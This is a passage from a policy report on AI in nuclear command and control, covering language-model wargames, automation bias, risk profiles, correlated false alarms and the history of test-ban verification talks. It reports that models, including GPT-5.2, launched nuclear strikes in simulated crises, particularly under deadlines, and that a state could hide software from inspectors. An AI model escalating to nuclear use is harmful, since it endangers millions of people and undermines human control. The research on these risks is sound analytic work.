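Payne anticipates part of this criticism. He writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that he made the scenarios artificial on purpose. He ran them because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI as an aid to judgement, and because simulations could become a cheap way to study crises if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, makes a similar case for using AI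 to question strategists' assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but the 95% is still not an estimate of what a fielded system would do, because such a system would have other instructions and probably other training, and an officer would read its output.

The finding about deadlines is more useful to negotiators. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. Payne concludes that anyone testing a model for safety has to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. He concedes that he did not test deadlines separately from scenarios, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for time pressure to be the likely cause. The sample is small, but one model that is passive in one set of games and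 launches nuclear strikes in another is enough to show that passing one test proves little.

The models' forecasts may matter more for NC3 than their decisions to strike, because a decision-support tool is more likely to predict an adversary's next move than to order an attack. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149, on a scale that goes up to 1,000 for all-out war. In games with deadlines, some forecasts failed when they were most important. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini correctly warned that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but wrongly predicted that none would come.

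Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 usually held back because of its training, in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this without the details of the training. Company secrets, like government secrets, therefore limit what outside experts can find out. A negotiator who wants to know why a model behaves as it does may need a company to cooperate.

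However, Payne has put his code and results online. A Chinese or Russian specialist who distrusts the findings can rerun the games with different models and prompts, and delegations could then argue about a test they can all repeat. The games will need to be rerun anyway, because companies often replace their models. Other tests are also appearing, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers proliferation and arms control scenarios as well as escalation.

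### How people respond to a machine's advice

Human control only helps if the person in control can recognise a wrong answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports what is probably the largest public experiment on this in a security setting. The experiment tested how 9,000 adults used advice from a person or an AI program in an identification task. The participants came from nine countries whose AI industries differ in strength. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

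Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those with the strongest background. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. Reliance on AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

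If officers follow the same curve, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to accept a false alarm. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI at random, and those who have one may differ in other ways from those who don't. The participants were also members of the public doing a task in a survey. A duty officer has years of training, colleagues in the room and written procedures, and knows that a mistake could kill millions of people. Those differences could make the officer more cautious or more dependent on the machine.

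Two other kinds of evidence come closer to showing how real commanders would act, though both are weaker in other respects. The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, ran two tabletop exercises with experts from all of the P5, including defence practitioners. Saltini (2023) reports in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that many participants turned to traditional systems instead of AI during the simulated crisis. They tended to trust an AI recommendation when it agreed with what they already believed. Younger participants were more willing to trust the AI, perhaps because they were more familiar with the technology. The exercises had no control group and Saltini gives no figures, so the results only suggest what to measure.

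Accident records show how people use automated systems in their jobs. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. The military cases are the closest to early warning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. These incidents are good evidence that training does not remove automation bias. They do not give an error rate, because nobody compiles the cases in which an operator rightly overruled the machine and nothing happened.

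In an article on AI and strategic stability, Horowitz (2026) now expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His own experiment only partly supports this, since the bias levelled off among the best informed, and the tabletop exercises suggest that familiarity increases trust at some stage. He also argues that a state's confidence that its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate matters more than experience, because secure states have less reason than insecure ones to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If he is right, the survivability of an arsenal, which outsiders can at least estimate, is a better guide to the danger than the quality of its operators' training.

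Only a test with a warning centre's own staff could show how often they would accept a false alarm. The evaluators would have to insert false alarms into an exercise and vary what the officers could check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other bodies. One policy option that the federation drew from the meeting is a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems, which would cover the combined performance of people and software. External experts could design such a test without secret information and practise it on a surrogate system, but the state would have to run it.

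### Rating the risk of a model

Saltini has also proposed a way to compare AI systems before anyone installs them. Her risk profile for the European Leadership Network contains five criteria for the technology and two for its place in NC3. It has no numerical scale, and she does not use it to score any individual model. She suggests that others could develop it into a scoring system and use that to decide which models a moratorium should cover. Her general remarks on large language models provide enough information to complete the profile in words for one case.

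| Criterion | What it covers | A large language model that suggests responses in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether people can understand how the model reaches its conclusions | Low |
| Generalisability | How well it adapts to different tasks and subjects | High |
| Performance | How well it does on standard tests | High |
| Scalability | How far it improves with more data and computing power | High |
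| Reliability | Confident errors, weakness to cyberattack, poor fit with human values | Low |
| Area of use | Low, moderate, high or very high impact | High impact |
| Autonomy | One automated task, partial automation, or full autonomy | Partial, if a person makes the crucial decisions |

External experts can assess the first five criteria for a commercial model, or for a military one if its maker cooperates. The last two depend on what a government plans to do with the model. A delegation can therefore use the profile to see which criteria its technical advisers can help with and which it has to ask the other side about.

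But two delegations could agree on all seven entries and still disagree about which system was safer, because there is no rule for weighing an opaque model that rarely errs against a transparent one that errs more often. Saltini treats strong performance partly as a warning sign, because the most capable models are also the hardest to understand, while a military buyer would count it as an advantage.

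The categories of impact are also open to dispute. Saltini rates suggesting courses of action during a crisis and identifying launch preparations as high impact, but she rates analysing sensor data as moderate, although the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 began at that stage. She partly corrects for this with an example in which an opaque, error-prone vision model poses a high risk if it helps to analyse satellite images. Participants in the Washington meeting also thought that merging data from early-warning sensors could increase the risk of an accident. They agreed with Saltini about the extremes, seeing less danger in research and development and extreme danger in decision support. Experts seem to agree fairly well about the two ends of the scale but much less about the middle, which includes early warning.

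Saltini describes the profile as a foundation that needs further research and contributions from industry and universities. The European Leadership Network's next attempt, *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024), includes a checklist of open-ended questions that a state can use to look for risks in its own systems. This suits a secret subject because the people who know the answers can give them in private, but it also means that each government judges itself.

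A more technical weakness of the 2023 profile is that it rates one system at a time. The danger of a false alarm depends heavily on what other sources the officers can consult, and on whether those sources could be wrong for the same reason. In her 2025 brief, Saltini adds back-up systems to the factors that determine risk, and an outsider can calculate how much they matter.

### What a second alarm is worth

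Suppose that one in 100,000 of the unusual events a warning sensor picks up is a real attack, and that a classifier raises an alarm for 99% of real attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. With these invented figures, only about one alarm in 100 would be for a real attack, even though the classifier sounds excellent.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm means an attack. It divides the probability of a correct alarm by the probability of any alarm, correct or false:

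(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

So an alarm from this classifier means about a 1% chance of attack, because harmless alerts vastly outnumber attacks and misclassifying even a tiny share of them produces many false alarms. In 100 million alerts, there would be 1,000 attacks. The classifier would catch 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

The officers could add a second sensor with its own, equally good classifier, and act only when both raise an alarm. If the two classifiers make their errors independently, the second will repeat only one in a thousand of the first one's false alarms. That leaves about 100 false double alarms and 980 correct ones, so the chance that a double alarm means a real attack rises to about 91%. If the second classifier instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 50,000 false double alarms remain, and the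 chance is only about 2%.

| What the officers see | Real attacks per 100 million alerts | False alarms per 100 million alerts | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 50,000 | About 2% |

Nobody knows how many alerts will turn out to be attacks, and a leader in a severe crisis would have good reason to assume more than one in 100,000. If one in 1,000 were real, a single alarm would mean about a 50% chance of attack. A second alarm would raise the chance to 99.9% if the two were independent, but only to about 66% with the shared errors.

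However, the second alarm's effect on the odds of an attack does not depend on this guess. The odds are the chance that there is an attack divided by the chance that there is not. Under Bayes' rule, an independent second alarm multiplies them by 990, which is 99% divided by 0.1%. A second alarm with shared errors multiplies them by 99% divided by 50%, or about two.

If the second classifier repeats even one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, the chance of attack after two alarms falls from 91% to about 50%. Using two kinds of sensor, as the United States does, does not prevent these shared errors if they come from shared software or from a gap in both training sets. For example, if neither training set contained a certain type of space rocket, both classifiers might mistake its first launch for an attack. According to Saltini, participants in the European Leadership Network's exercises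 similarly stressed the importance of separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data sources.

An external expert could therefore advise a delegation to put some specific questions to the other side, without knowing a single secret figure:

- Did the classifiers in the two channels learn from the same launches or the same simulations?
- Does the software in one channel receive the output of the other?
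- When one channel gave a false alarm in tests, how often did the other do so too?
- Can the duty officers look at sensor data that no shared program has processed?

A government could answer the first two questions, and probably the last, without disclosing a radar's range or a classifier's error rate. Other governments would have no easy way to check the answers. But preparing them requires a government to find out whether its own channels are independent, which is useful for it to know whatever it tells its rivals.

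The third question is harder, even for the system's owner. Suppose evaluators run 100,000 harmless test alerts. The first classifier will raise about 100 false alarms. If the second repeats none of them, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true overlap, the share of the first classifier's false alarms that the second repeats, is below 3%. But with an overlap of 3%, alarms from both classifiers would mean only about a 25% chance of attack. Showing that the overlap is as low as the 0.1% expected of independent classifiers would take millions of test alerts. Most of those would have to come from simulations, and if the same simulations had been used to train both classifiers, the test could miss the errors they share.

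## What did scientists achieve in the nuclear test ban talks?

Scientists from rival nuclear powers have worked together longest on detecting secret nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of detection posts. Their agreement began to break down within five months, and nobody built the network. From 1976 to 1996, a Group of Scientific Experts, also in Geneva, designed and tried out a sparser network of seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground. That design became the core of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996.

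### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had alarmed the public. A test ban looked like a manageable first step towards disarmament, but the United States would not sign one without a system for catching violators. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists design one before politicians negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a test ban was a political matter, but he accepted the proposal in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two sides misunderstood each other. Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

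The conference lasted from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent one joint team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows that politics influenced the choice of scientists from the start. Of the three leading Americans, Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat. The US State Department sent three junior observers.

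Officially, the experts only had to establish which methods could detect nuclear explosions, how well each worked, and what a control system would need. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with many participants, reports that US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat this as "a purely scientific technical job". One of Dulles's few political instructions was that the system must also cover mainland China. Washington did not recognise the Chinese government, so the scientists could not mention China and had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

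The experts agreed fairly easily about detecting explosions in the air and in the oceans, which produce sound waves, radio pulses or radioactive debris. Underground explosions were much harder because a deep one traps its debris, and the only signal that reaches distant instruments is a seismic wave much like an earthquake's. The scientists also had data from only one such test, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT), roughly a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

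The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground at some stations first moves down. For this test, the experts wanted a clear signal at five or more stations, which meant placing the stations close together. The Soviets suggested relying on existing earthquake stations, but the Western scientists objected that a technician could switch a few wires and make an upward movement appear as a downward one.

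The number of monitoring posts depended on the smallest explosion that the network had to identify. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts, while the Soviets offered about 100. The Western team then suggested aiming for five kilotons. The conference adopted a compromise proposed by William Penney, the head of the British delegation, with 160 to 170 posts on land (about 60 of them on islands) and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify at least 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more. It would also detect one-kiloton explosions, but could seldom distinguish them from earthquakes.

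That left an estimated 20 to 100 events a year, each as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, that only inspectors on the ground could explain. That December, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* noted that each inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The two sides agreed on having inspections, but not on who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

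Even so, the discussions changed some positions. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, the Soviets first presented theoretical ranges for detecting sound waves. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviets largely accepted. The Soviets took several weeks to agree to collecting debris by aircraft, which touched on their fears of spying, apparently because they were waiting for instructions from Moscow. They also accepted 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff. Scoville had heard colleagues predict that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could cheat, but he concluded the opposite, partly because they had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions.

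Neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked, so the Soviets mostly presented theory and the Americans used data that were already public. According to Jacobson and Stein, Fedorov made one exception. He announced that Soviet instruments had detected 32 explosions in the American test series then under way, and he gave the time of each. The Americans had planned 32 explosions, but two attempts had failed, so his list must have come from a source other than instruments, possibly ships listening to American radio traffic.

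### How the agreement came apart

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a treaty and offered to suspend American testing for a year once they began. The talks opened on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had carried out several more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II, and its seismologists used them to check the experts' estimates.

In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed monitoring network would identify 90% of seismic events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above five kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that the number of earthquakes indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions was probably 700 to 3,000 a year, rather than 20 to 100. He estimated that 100 to 500 of them occurred in the Soviet Union and China. Each might have required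 an inspection, and the Soviets already regarded inspections as a cover for espionage.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. In November and December 1959, their scientists met the Americans and British in Technical Working Group 2. Much of the argument was about how an explosion's seismic magnitude depends on its yield. The Americans fitted their data with M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviets, who left out some of the smaller explosions and recalculated other values, preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

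For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so the 0.55 gap means that the American formula implies about 3.5 times as many earthquakes as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The two delegations' first figures, 25,000 and 7,400 a year, differ by about the same factor.

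Seismologists later found that the relation depends heavily on the rock. Richards and Zavales cite formulas from 1981 and 1992 in which one kiloton produces a magnitude of 3.92 at the Nevada test site but 4.45 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. They also estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year. The last two rows of the table combine these figures with the tenfold rule, so they are only rough estimates.

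| Estimate | Earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton underground explosion |
|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 10,000 |
| American scientists, 1959 | 25,000 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 7,400, later 3,000 |
| Calculated from later data, for Nevada | About 9,000 |
| Calculated from later data, for the Soviet site | About 2,700 |

On these figures, the two delegations were arguing over a single number when the correct number differed between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The 1958 estimate was about right for Nevada. The final Soviet estimate was about right for Kazakhstan, although the Soviets had reached it through a doubtful selection of American data. The American estimate was much too high for either place, and Romney's figures for five kilotons were even further off. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could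 not be distinguished from explosions was about zero a year.

In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under Rainier's conditions. Richards and Zavales now consider this plausible. The report could have given the Americans an early hint, but Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, said that he did not accept it because the Soviets had kept secret the details needed to confirm it.

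Latter was also the main author of the theory that most frightened supporters of a ban. An explosion in tightly packed rock permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. Latter calculated that if a state set off the bomb in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be so low that the rock would spring back, and the signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

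The Soviets first refused to discuss the theory, then attacked it. One of their scientists suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter, who opposed a test ban, had come to help end testing or to prevent its end. This was a fair question about Latter, but Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, presented the theory alongside him. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was valid in principle but argued that nobody had shown it could work in practice.

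Experiments partly supported both sides. Small chemical explosions in 1960 confirmed that cavities weakened the signal, but by a factor of less than 300. An American government panel had already estimated that the likely reduction was about a factor of ten. The cavities were also hard to dig. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of only 100 tons, which was expected to cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it didn't need to hide the work.

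After these disputes, negotiators bargained over which tests to ban and how many inspections to allow. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and to allow 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Later formulas equate that magnitude with about ten kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the Soviet site, so the limit would have restricted Soviet testing much more than anyone realised. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

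In July 1963 the three governments gave up on a comprehensive ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their treaty has no monitoring system, because each state could detect violations with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, believes the treaty aided the arms race by making these tests routine.

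### A political question in technical form

The scientists at Geneva could calculate how many posts would identify 90% of explosions above five kilotons, but not whether a treaty was safe if smaller explosions might be missed. That depended on what a state could learn from small tests, how likely it was to cheat, and how much a limit on testing was worth. Jacobson and Stein report that the US government never decided how large an undetected explosion it could accept and left the matter to its delegation. The delegation made this decision about military risk to keep the network affordable, moving from one kiloton to five when one kiloton turned out to need 650 posts.

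That autumn Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, complained that the United States had been forced into a critical policy decision after exploring "only its technical aspects". This is a little unfair to the government, because the National Security Council had spent about 40 minutes of a 45-minute discussion on how a test ban would affect American and Soviet military strength, and only five on detection. But the scientists' instructions did not reflect that discussion.

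By the end of 1959, a scientist's nationality predicted his position on every disputed point, including which seismograph was better and which data to exclude. Barth finds no evidence that governments had ordered the scientists to disagree, and thinks that the Americans at least were sincere. There was so little data that it could support either side. The delegations also feared different mistakes. An American who suspected the Soviets of cheating would want to count as suspicious every earthquake that might hide a test, while a Soviet scientist could expect each addition to that count to bring foreign inspectors.

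Bethe and Latter wanted opposite policies but agreed about cavities, so nationality did not fully explain the scientists' technical views. They and Romney also sat with Penney on a joint American and British panel that reviewed the new data, and the Office of the Historian's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* records common conclusions. Allies evidently found it easier to agree because they would not face the consequences as adversaries.

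Disagreement over the status of the 1958 report made matters worse. Fedorov saw it as a bargain in which his government had made concessions, and he treated the text as binding, while the Americans saw it as a scientific finding that new data could overturn. Both positions had shifted by 1962, when the Soviets argued that scientific advances had made an international system unnecessary and Western governments cited the 1958 report to show that one was needed.

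Involving scientists before the governments had settled the politics still had benefits. Without an agreed report, treaty negotiations would probably not have begun in October 1958. A pause in testing began soon after they opened and lasted until September 1961. The dispute also led the United States to spend heavily on seismology. Federal support for the field was about $0.7 million a year before 1960, and the Defense Department then increased research funding more than thirtyfold. According to Richards and Zavales, monitoring by the late 1960s was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

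In November 1958 delegations met in Geneva for a second conference of experts, on ways of preventing surprise attack, but their governments had not agreed on what it should cover. The Americans wanted to discuss how to monitor missiles and aircraft, while the Soviets wanted to discuss inspection zones and force reductions in Europe. Each side rejected the other's agenda, and the conference broke up after six weeks without results. In the test ban talks, the two sides had at least agreed on what they were trying to detect.

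Scientists also influenced governments that had no nuclear weapons. In 1962 the negotiations moved to a committee of eighteen states, eight of them non-aligned. Many of the non-aligned delegates suspected that the West was exaggerating the technical problems. American scientists, including Kennedy's adviser Jerome Wiesner, came to Geneva to explain the difference between detecting an event and identifying it as an explosion, and gradually won the delegates' confidence. The non-aligned states then supported a partial ban, which had been only an American fallback position.

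Alva Myrdal of Sweden made the suggestion that lasted longest. She counted about 800 seismic stations already operating around the world and proposed linking them instead of building a special network. This would cost less, and she thought scientists would stay interested in stations where they could continue their own research but would have little enthusiasm for policing a treaty. The non-aligned states also wanted scientists to make up the commission in charge of the network. The Western governments put "scientific" in the commission's name but reserved the seats for states.

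### The Group of Scientific Experts

In March 1976 Sweden proposed that the Geneva disarmament conference create an expert group on seismic monitoring, and the conference did so on 22 July. According to Console in *The GSE Story*, the group had to specify an international monitoring system based on a global network of existing and planned stations. Its members worked out how to collect and exchange the data and how well such a system would detect and locate seismic events. They left governments to decide whether that performance was good enough for a treaty.

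This decision had undone the agreement of 1958, and the group avoided it for twenty years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the group's research as "unconnected to political negotiations". But governments nominated the members, so they were governmental experts rather than independent ones, though many of them ran seismic research professionally. Svein Mykkeltveit, for example, was a research scientist who represented Norway from 1986. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired the group from 1983 to 1996 (*Ola Dahlman*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

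The group had unusual freedom for a diplomatic body. It had long-term mandates, chose its own leaders and organised its own work. Research institutes in many countries supplied the instruments, staff and money, and the group's sessions in Geneva were a small part of the effort.

The Group of Scientific Experts tested its plans in three worldwide trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly summary measurements, such as the time and strength of a wave's arrival at a station. These take up little space, but other countries have to trust whoever made them. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed that states also exchange waveforms, which are full recordings that anyone can use to repeat the measurements. That summer, a private American group set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

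The second trial, which ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, included waveforms. In it, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days, according to the Conference on Disarmament, the group's parent body. National centres sent the data to experimental international centres, which processed them and returned the results to all participants. For the third trial, the group operated a prototype of the permanent system. The prototype began full operation on 1 January 1995, and in its second year 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were supplying data, the Conference on Disarmament reported.

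### What reached the treaty, and why it took twenty years

Governments began negotiating the CTBT in January 1994. Their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, instructed them to take the group's work into account. The treaty of September 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. This network resembles the one used in the third trial but is somewhat larger. An International Data Centre in Vienna processes the recordings and gives the results to all member states, as the experimental centres had done.

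The treaty also separates measurement from judgement, much as the group had. The data centre reports the time, place and strength of an event, and each government decides for itself whether the event was a nuclear explosion. The old dispute about who could order an inspection ended in a political bargain rather than a seismological formula. An inspection requires at least 30 votes from a 51-member executive council.

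Members of the group brought their experience to the treaty organisation. Mykkeltveit helped to plan the third trial, advised Norway's foreign ministry and then worked on verification at the organisation until 2019, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute. Dahlman chaired the organisation's working group on verification. The CTBTO (2025) reported that the organisation's secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries by July 2025.

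Ringdal (1996), writing as the treaty was being completed, credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring methods. The other three detect radioactive particles, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. No comparable group had spent twenty years on those methods, yet negotiators fitted them into the treaty within three years. A shorter effort might therefore have been enough once governments wanted a ban. But negotiators added the other methods partly by copying the seismic network, which most of their governments had already used.

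Politics was the main cause of the twenty-year delay. If monitoring was already good enough by the late 1960s to meet the American standard of 1963, seismology cannot be the main reason the treaty took until 1996. For most of the 1980s the United States wanted to continue testing, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the pressure to do so. The group's mandate gave it no way to shorten the delay, but it used the time to move from exchanging summaries of seismic data to exchanging waveforms, and to give laboratories in dozens of countries practice with the same procedures.

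Good monitoring could not bring the treaty into force either, because that requires ratification by 44 named states. The treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, but some of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The European Leadership Network (2025) warns of a growing risk of renewed testing, citing Russia's withdrawal of its ratification and American statements in favour of tests.

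### How far the comparison with AI holds

When the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test in October 1961, six stations of a new American network and one in Sweden recorded the seismic waves, which the Soviets could not stop from crossing the border. Experts on AI in NC3 cannot expect the same advantage, because a computer in a warning centre sends out no comparable signal. Other states cannot tell from abroad whether it runs a neural network or a list of rules, or whether the duty officer can override it.

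Seismologists could also practise without using any state's secrets. About 20 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur every day, and seismologists can use each one to test whether a network can detect, locate and identify an event. The 34 countries in the 1991 trial did not need nuclear explosions to find out how well their system worked. By contrast, false alarms in nuclear warning centres are rare, and governments usually keep the records secret. Experts from rival states would have to make their own test cases, and could never be sure that these resembled the data the real software receives.

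The Earth also stayed the same while scientists corrected their mistakes. The rock under the Soviet test site produced stronger signals than the Americans assumed in 1959, but once seismologists had measured the difference, the correction remained valid. A finding about a machine-learning model may no longer hold after its developers retrain it. Military organisations often keep old software for decades, so this problem may be smaller inside NC3 than in the commercial market, though only the owner would know which version was running.

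Cheating on an AI agreement would also be easier. A state that wanted to muffle a nuclear explosion had to dig a huge cavity in secret, and the American attempt to dig even a small one ran into trouble. To hide a program's purpose, a state could show inspectors one version and use another. The cavity theory damaged the test ban talks before anyone had shown that the method was practical. AI specialists could think of many evasions that are clearly practical, so any talks that began with verification would immediately face the objection that states could cheat undetected.

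It was also clear what the test ban prohibited. A nuclear explosion either happened or did not, even if the instrument readings could be disputed. "Human control" has no agreed meaning, and scientists could not design a system to detect its absence until someone had defined it.

The comparison fits the group's working methods better than its network. Experts from several countries could run the same test cases through the same publicly available classifiers and exchange full results, as seismologists exchanged waveforms, so that nobody had to rely on another country's summary. They might report how often a second classifier repeats the first one's false alarms. Governments would then decide whether an overlap of one in a hundred is tolerable, as with the choice between one kiloton and five. Governments have shown some interest in copying the model for other purposes. In 2025, UN members were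 considering a group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament, according to VERTIC (2025), a non-profit that specialises in verification.

Such a group would have to work much faster than the seismologists did. Their first and second trials were seven years apart, in 1984 and 1991, but earthquakes did not change in that time. A language model from the start of a seven-year programme would be obsolete long before the end, which is another reason to prefer tests that anyone can rerun.

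## What have unofficial meetings of experts contributed?

Governments nominated the seismologists who designed the test ban's monitoring network. Other scientists from the rival powers met unofficially throughout the Cold War, and historians can trace a few government decisions to these contacts. The best-documented cases date from 1986 to 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Unofficial meetings on AI in NC3 have so far produced recommendations, but there is no public evidence that a nuclear-armed state has acted on them.

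### Pugwash and the academies

The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and scientists from East and West held the first one in 1957. Scientists were meant to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits the scientists' conferences of the period with laying the groundwork for the partial test ban of 1963.

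Soviet scientists claimed much more. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report for the leaders of the Academy of Sciences tracing six agreements to Pugwash proposals. They included the partial test ban, the NPT and the new Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. Evangelista (2023) quotes the report, which comes from a Moscow archive, in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Millionshchikov had reason to exaggerate because he was trying to justify continued government support.

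*Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista's history of unofficial expert networks, gives Pugwash a significant part in preparing the ABM Treaty. This is his most convincing claim. If one side can shoot down missiles, the other may build more of them to be sure it can retaliate, so defences can speed up an arms race. Soviet participants in Pugwash did not accept this reasoning at first, and their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. Abrams (2001), in *The End of the Cold War*, praised *Unarmed Forces* for comparing the scientists' influence with other explanations. Many observers still consider that influence negligible.

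The dispute is hard to settle because many of the records are secret and much of the influence would have passed through private conversations. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

The American and Soviet academies of sciences had their own channel for arms control talks. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences had a new committee to discuss arms control with foreign colleagues, and its members included physicists who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. Two Soviet physicists, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, had benefited from discussions with such advisers, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran,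 2026). In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan for space-based missile defences. Velikhov then formed a committee of Soviet scientists to work with Americans more widely, and Sagdeev led studies that advised Moscow to develop cheap countermeasures instead of copying the American plan.

In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, visited Moscow, where his hosts insisted that there could be no disarmament while the Star Wars missile defence programme continued. Stone replied that Star Wars would lose its political support in the United States once cuts in offensive weapons were under way. An official American negotiator could hardly have given this advice, because it told the Soviets how to defeat his own president's programme.

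### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

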